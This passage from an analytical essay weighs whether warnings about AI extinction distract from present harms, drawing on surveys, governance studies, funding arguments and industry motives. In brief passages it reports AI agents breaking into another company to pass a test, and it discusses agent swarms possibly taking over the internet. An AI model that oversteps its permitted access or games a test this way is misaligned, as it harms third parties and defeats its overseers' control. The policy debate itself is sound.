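Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results because some of that many would look true by chance. The only figure that supports the objection, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger experiment in June. There, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

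The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about biased software. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on Less Wrong, concluded that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

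A person answering a questionnaire can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament with limited time for debate has to leave some out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly says that the experiments count against a simple version of the objection as it applies to individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

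Warnings about extinction may not even be a very good way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argued that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure.

### News coverage, laws and money

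Ten months later, a warning about extinction did get a great deal of attention. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the summer's hacking by AI agents had received orders of magnitude less coverage than Coxon did.

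Narayanan and Kapoor blame the limited coverage of the hacks on a warped media environment that favours existential risk over better-founded concerns. But the hacks had already had several weeks to become a big story, so Coxon can hardly have pushed them off the front page. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that hacks are in the news every day and that these did no known harm to ordinary people, which is a more convincing explanation.

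When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important issue, only about half a per cent name AI or advancing technology. People say they are concerned about AI when somebody else brings it up, but few bring it up themselves. Present harms and future risks from AI may therefore lose more attention to issues such as the price of groceries than to each other.

The evidence about laws is better. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model classified each document by which of 24 risks it covered and in how much detail. The documents covered security, robustness (whether a system works reliably) and failures of governance more often than most social, economic and environmental harms. Most documents that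 mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences.

This partly supports the critics, since the documents neglect some present harms. But the documents also neglect "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact and are the category closest to machines acting together. If lawmakers have been distracted from pollution and lost jobs, it was mostly by ordinary computer security.

A wider collection of more than 1,000 documents, still mostly American, shows a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* lists privacy, a present harm, among the five risks that the most documents cover. The five least covered include environmental harm, the concentration of power and, again, multi-agent risks. Machines pursuing their own goals appear in neither list. According to the map, its AI classifier misunderstood "governance failure", so the high count for that category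 is unreliable.

Counting documents is a crude way to measure legal protection because, as Hung and colleagues note, general laws may already cover a harm that AI documents barely mention. An employer who uses software to reject women still breaks discrimination law, for example, but no older law covers software that prevents people from switching it off. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they handled 29 kinds of risk, and the average was 0.64. The instruments barely addressed economic and social risks, and hardly anything in them was enforceable. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that governments have done little about AI risks of any kind.

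A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In the United States, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing for loss of control went a year without a vote.

The balance may have shifted since the last of the documents Hung and colleagues studied. MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, an Argentine article about Gebru, reports her complaint that bills from Senator Bernie Sanders follow companies' technical announcements more and more quickly. She thinks politicians write bad laws because they rely on press releases instead of asking mathematicians. If she is right, Congress spending too little time on each bill is a bigger problem than it spending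 too long on extreme risks.

There seems to be no reliable comparison of what the world spends on present harms from AI and on the risk of a takeover, partly because the same research can address both. For example, work on getting a language model to follow instructions might prevent bad medical answers now and a takeover in the future.

The objection that this subject draws resources away from present harms is more plausible for public money and researchers' time than for private donations. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to RAND's work on AGI, has long feared an AI accident, and he would probably not have given the same sum to a study of biased hiring software. But officials can move government research money from one subject to another, and a young computer scientist can write only one doctoral thesis. Nobody has shown how large the effect is.

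### Weighing a certain harm against an uncertain disaster

Huw Price, the philosopher who helped to found the Cambridge centre, replied to Nature's editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule to chest pain. They examine many people whose hearts turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting an hour.

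He suggests commercial aviation as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. It isn't obvious what counts as one flight for AI, but the answer may not matter much. If a year counts as one flight, even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to about 1 in 20,000 per flight, some 500 times the limit.

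Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because it covers when to take a risk seriously but not how much to spend on it. The hospital can keep its threshold low because checking a heart takes few resources. If every check occupied an operating theatre for a day, other patients would die waiting, and the hospital would have to be more selective about whom it checked.

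The budget should depend on how much good the next million dollars would do, not on which of the two harms is larger. Suppose a police department could spend the million on checking facial recognition matches and be certain of preventing 20 wrongful arrests. The same million spent on research into uprisings might reduce the chance of everyone dying by one in a billion, which would save 8 lives in expectation, or by one in a trillion, which would save 0.008. Most people would choose the research in the first case and the police department in the second, but nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

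The critics have a fair point that work on present harms can show results. If wrongful arrests do not fall, a police department can try something else. There is no comparable way to tell whether a research centre has reduced the risk of extinction, and the expected-loss calculation for studying an unlikely uprising has the same weakness.

The uncertainty is also a reason not to put all resources into one subject. The first few researchers on a neglected problem can usually do the easiest and most useful work, so later researchers add less. Someone who thinks present harms deserve most of the money could still want a few people to study uprisings.

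Some critics would reject the calculation because they think people whom AI is already hurting have a claim to help that does not depend on how many others might die later. The article on the UN compact adds that richer countries tend to set the priorities, while the harms often fall on poorer ones. This is a serious argument about fairness, although a catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries, who would have had even less say in causing it.

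### Measures that would help with both

The choice would be easier if the same measures dealt with both kinds of harm. In the Boston Globe, research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, argue that surveillance, discrimination and a possible catastrophe share a cause, which is that companies gain by putting their own interests first. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise say that fixing current problems could help to prevent extinction.

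Independent testing could help detect both present harms and signs of future danger. An inspector who wants to know whether a hiring program rejects women needs access to the program and its records. The same kind of access would let another inspector look for signs that a system hides what it is doing. Liability would also give companies a reason to prevent all but the very largest accidents. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones, so a regulator that considered only present harms might make future harms worse.

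Present harms may also make a disaster more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI could increase dangers from other sources, even without superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk is similar. On either view, work against disinformation or surveillance is partly work on existential risk.

Some measures would address only a future uprising or only present harms. Making AI more obedient would reduce the risk of an uprising but would do nothing for people in Gaza, since Lavender did what the army wanted. Reducing the water that data centres use for cooling would help their neighbours without making a takeover less likely. Other measures could help with one problem and worsen the other. If a government allowed only two or three trusted companies to build powerful AI, it might find them easier to supervise, but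 it would add to the concentration of power that Gebru is worried about.

### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Another charge is that companies encourage talk of extinction because they profit from it. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who say their products could kill everyone are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. The article's illustration is a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Fortune, 2026) makes the milder claim that a warning can also work as an advertisement.

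The evidence for this is mostly about timing. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* calls it curious that Coxon's warning came shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. It also says AI executives commonly issue ominous warnings and then raise huge sums.

That pattern is weak evidence, because AI companies raise money so often that almost anything they say comes shortly before they raise more. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm grew together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made others more worried about AI.

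Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings are bad for business. After Coxon resigned, politicians called for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. If this was marketing, it says, it was "a massive failure". The argument is persuasive about Coxon, who was leaving anyway, but less so about executives. Their warnings could attract investors while annoying voters, and could have been meant as marketing even if they failed.

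Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, the warnings are less likely to be advertising, because advertisers would have little reason to tone them down in public.

An older argument is that the companies cannot believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) said that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, said in TheWrap that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. This is a weak defence of their conduct, but it explains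 how a person could believe the warning and keep developing AI.

Critics make contradictory accusations about what AI companies want from regulation. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that companies describe their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. The Nation reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Breakthrough Journal mentions another suspicion, that companies want everyone to slow down because they are tired of spending so much on a race nobody can win.

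Gebru thinks the companies want too little regulation, while Sacks thinks they want too much. Both could be right about different companies or different rules, but "regulatory capture" can't explain everything if it predicts both. This can be checked by comparing what companies say with what they lobby for, as The Boston Globe's writers did to some extent in 2023. They said that companies supported regulation in theory but resisted particular proposals that would affect their business, such as limits on training data, which fits Gebru's version better.

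*Examining Popular Arguments* accepts that executives who push for self-regulation could distract people from present harms, but finds less evidence that they use talk of extinction to do so. Companies' statements show much concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands, and OpenAI's restrictive agreements seemed to discourage discussion of every kind of harm.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

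If AI companies profit from warnings, that is a reason to check the warnings, but it doesn't make them false. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes this point about left-wing critics who reflexively dismissed Coxon. The article expresses strong suspicion of the industry and scorn for employees' percentages, but still concludes that developers are building something that often does what they did not intend.

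The argument about motives can also be used against anyone. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs. Gebru also has a book coming out, but that is no reason to think she is wrong about bias. A company would have an even more obvious motive for saying its products were perfectly safe.

A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Price says decision-makers should ignore attacks on the character of people who give warnings unless the attacks bear on their credibility. Such attacks sometimes do bear on credibility here, because the companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced models. Reports by outsiders who have read the records, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July break-in, are therefore stronger evidence than an employee's estimate, however sincere.

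People were also worried about machines before the AI companies existed. Price and Martin Rees were discussing the risk in Cambridge in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded, and neither was selling AI.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a better complaint, that journalists have treated people in the AI industry as the natural experts on extinction and put critics such as Bender in a "sceptics box". Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on whether a virus or a power cut could end civilisation, and a panel on the subject should probably include people who study those threats.

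### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings that extinction is near are "sincere but simply wrong". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which became one of the main reference points in the debate, sets out an alternative. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but which nobody treats as a separate species. They meant "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

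*AI as Normal Technology* advises governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock from any source. It opposes drastic measures that assume a superintelligence would be hard to control, because they would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises this advice fairly before disagreeing with the rest of the essay. On the essay's view, a study of the danger from robots should spend less time on the goals machines might have and more on how to keep services such as hospitals running.

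Several replies to *AI as Normal Technology* object to the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens thinks the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But she thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that Narayanan's comments seem to allow for gradual progress, over a few decades, to something very like AGI that could replace people in much of their work, which would be hard to call normal.

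For the risk of an uprising, the more important question is whether AI is a tool. The July break-in supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, since better security would have stopped much of it whatever the agents were trying to do. But the agents broke into another company to pass a test, and electricity does nothing similar. A failing power grid can be dangerous, but it does not try to get around the people repairing it.

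Their position, or at least its emphasis, has shifted somewhat since 2025. In the autumn 2026 essay on Coxon, they agree with people who worry about AI safety that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes. Their main example is pandemics. A 2019 report, published before COVID-19, estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, and governments still have not paid for most of it. They think this is because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

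They also consider a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. They call the wording somewhat hyperbolic but say that the possibility "deserves study at the very least", and they criticise computer security experts for showing so little interest in it. This is a considerable concession from two of the best-known sceptics, because a swarm that had taken over the internet would be out of human control in the ordinary sense.

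They have not accepted the case for studying extinction, and they still see AI as amplifying existing weaknesses. Breakthrough Journal similarly says that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are less novel than either side supposes. This disagreement hardly matters for much of the practical work. The players in RAND's robot exercise wished they had backup systems for food, finance and health care, which would be useful against a criminal, a hostile state or a rogue agent. The disagreement matters more for research on what AI systems are trying to do, which Narayanan and Kapoor would give less funding. People would need that research too if an AI system kept attacking after the first defence failed.
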